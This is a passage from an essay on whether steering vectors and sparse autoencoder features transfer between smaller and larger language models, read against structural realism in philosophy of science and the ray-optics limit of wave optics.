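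A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its output, for example to make it answer in French. When language vectors were moved between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they kept nearly their full effect for some languages and almost none for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success from 2B to 9B with steering toward capital letters, French and talk of dogs. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the transferred vectors changed the larger model's answers much as its own vectors did.

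Bello and colleagues offer another piece of evidence that is much weaker than it looks. They took the 16,384 SAE directions of each Gemma model and used a linear map to predict the smaller model's directions from the larger one's. The remaining error was about 114, far less than for random tables of the same size. But SAE directions normally have length 1, in which case the smaller model's whole table has a size of √16,384 = 128. The larger model's table has 3,584 columns, and even if the two were unrelated, a fit with that many columns would reduce the error to about

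$$128\sqrt{1-\frac{3584}{16384}}\approx 113.$$

The fit may be no better than chance, since the random tables could have given larger errors only because their entries were larger. A poor fit would not be surprising, because there is no reason for the first entry in one SAE to correspond to the first entry in the other.

The Gemma models are an exception to the rule that nobody builds networks to agree. According to Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2, Google trained both the 2B and the 9B model partly to imitate the predictions of a larger model, so they had the same kind of teacher as well as similar data.

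### Features that split, and relations that stay

Complete SAEs transfer less well than single directions. Chen and colleagues moved SAEs from smaller models to larger ones and found that they performed better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because the transferred directions cannot span the larger space. Further training of the transferred SAEs still reached a high accuracy with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

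In GPT-2, structural features also transferred fairly evenly, while features tied to content tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues call a feature structural if it still responds when another language model rewrites a sentence to change its content but keep its grammar. A feature for the last comma in a list is structural, unlike one for food. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, and that the way they handle grammar stays much the same.

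We can apply the same test to SAEs of different sizes trained on a single model, with the small dictionary as the earlier theory and the large one as its successor. Individual features often do not survive in the larger dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In an example of feature splitting, three features replaced it in a dictionary eight times as large, one mainly for the letters and another for the digits. The larger dictionary still passes the test, because the three features add up to roughly the original one.

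Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a photograph of a terrier contains both a dog direction and a terrier direction. An SAE trained to use few entries at once can use one instead of two by learning a combined direction for "dog and terrier". Its dog entry will then respond to hounds but not to terriers. David Chanin and colleagues described real cases in *A is for Absorption*, such as an entry for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", which had its own entry. Someone comparing dictionaries one entry at a time would conclude that the larger SAE had lost the general feature. But we can still detect whether there is a dog by adding the activations of the dog and terrier entries.

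In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that no dictionary size gives the true list of features. When they added entries from a larger sparse autoencoder's dictionary to a smaller one, some brought new information, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But they could break many of the larger dictionary's entries down into simpler ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, was roughly a sum of entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a larger dictionary is not necessarily closer to the basic units, and there may be no basic units to find.

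A limiting-case test that required each feature to survive would therefore fail, much as one that required physicists to keep the ether would. But these failures come from the SAE, because the underlying model is the same each time. Relations survive better, and a linear map with an offset preserves some of them exactly. If the step from English to French is the same for "dog" and "cat" in one model, it will be the same for both after the map. The map need not preserve distances or angles, so Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with considerable rearrangement. Dar's near-rotations preserve more, but none of the models Dar compared is a scaled-up version of another.

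### When the limit of the new theory is not the old one

Some philosophers doubt that physics itself meets the limiting-case requirement. In *The Devil in the Details*, Robert Batterman argues that the limits between physical theories are typically singular, meaning that behavior near the limit differs in kind from what the older theory describes. If so, it seems naive to expect representations at different levels of detail to connect smoothly.

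Ray optics and wave optics are a good example. Suppose two beams of brightness I meet at a point, and one has traveled farther than the other by a distance d. In ray optics, the brightness at that point is simply 2I. In wave optics, with wavelength λ, it is

$$4I\cos^2\left(\frac{\pi d}{\lambda}\right).$$

Ray optics is supposed to be the limit of wave optics as the wavelength shrinks to zero, but the brightness never settles at the ray-optics value of 2I. The formula gives 4I when d is 1,000 wavelengths, 0 when we shorten the wavelength slightly so that d is 1,000.5 wavelengths, and 4I again at 1,001. The brightness keeps swinging between 0 and 4I however short the wavelength becomes. Newton's momentum, in contrast, gets steadily closer to Einstein's as the speed falls.

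But Worrall asks for retention only where the old theory succeeded, and nobody tested ray optics at a single mathematical point. An eye or a camera collects light over a small area, and when the wavelength is short enough, that area contains many bright and dark bands. The cosine squared averages ½ over many bands, so the average intensity is 2I, as ray optics predicts. Wave optics need not retain predictions that failed, such as the ray-optics prediction of infinite brightness along the curve of light at the bottom of a cup.

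I think this reply works, but the averaging is an extra step that does not follow from the wave equation, and if we can add any step we like, we can make almost any two theories agree. For networks, we could similarly allow the simple map to include averaging over similar inputs, but only if we say so before we look at the results.

The objection weakens the PRH more than it weakens the limiting-case requirement. If the best descriptions of the world at different scales do not merge into one, models trained at different scales have no common representation to converge on, but each could still retain what its own predecessors got right.

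### Predecessors that share the data

So far, each test has covered a single transfer from one model to another, with the two differing in size by a factor of about two to five. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Worrall's optimism about structure rests on a long series of theories, and no one has tracked a feature through a comparable series of models.

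The larger difficulty is that successive models usually train on much the same data. All the Pythia models, for example, read the same collection of text in the same order. A larger model can therefore pass the test by learning the same quirks in the data as the smaller one. Maxwell's theory, in contrast, did not come from the experiments on light that supported Fresnel's. Bello and colleagues state their hypothesis only for models that train on the same text and divide it into the same tokens.

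A closer parallel to Fresnel and Maxwell would be to train the smaller and larger models on separate bodies of text, with different writers and subjects, and then try to recover the smaller model from the larger one. Features that could be learned from only one body of text should disappear, and we could see how much of the smaller model's success was lost with them.
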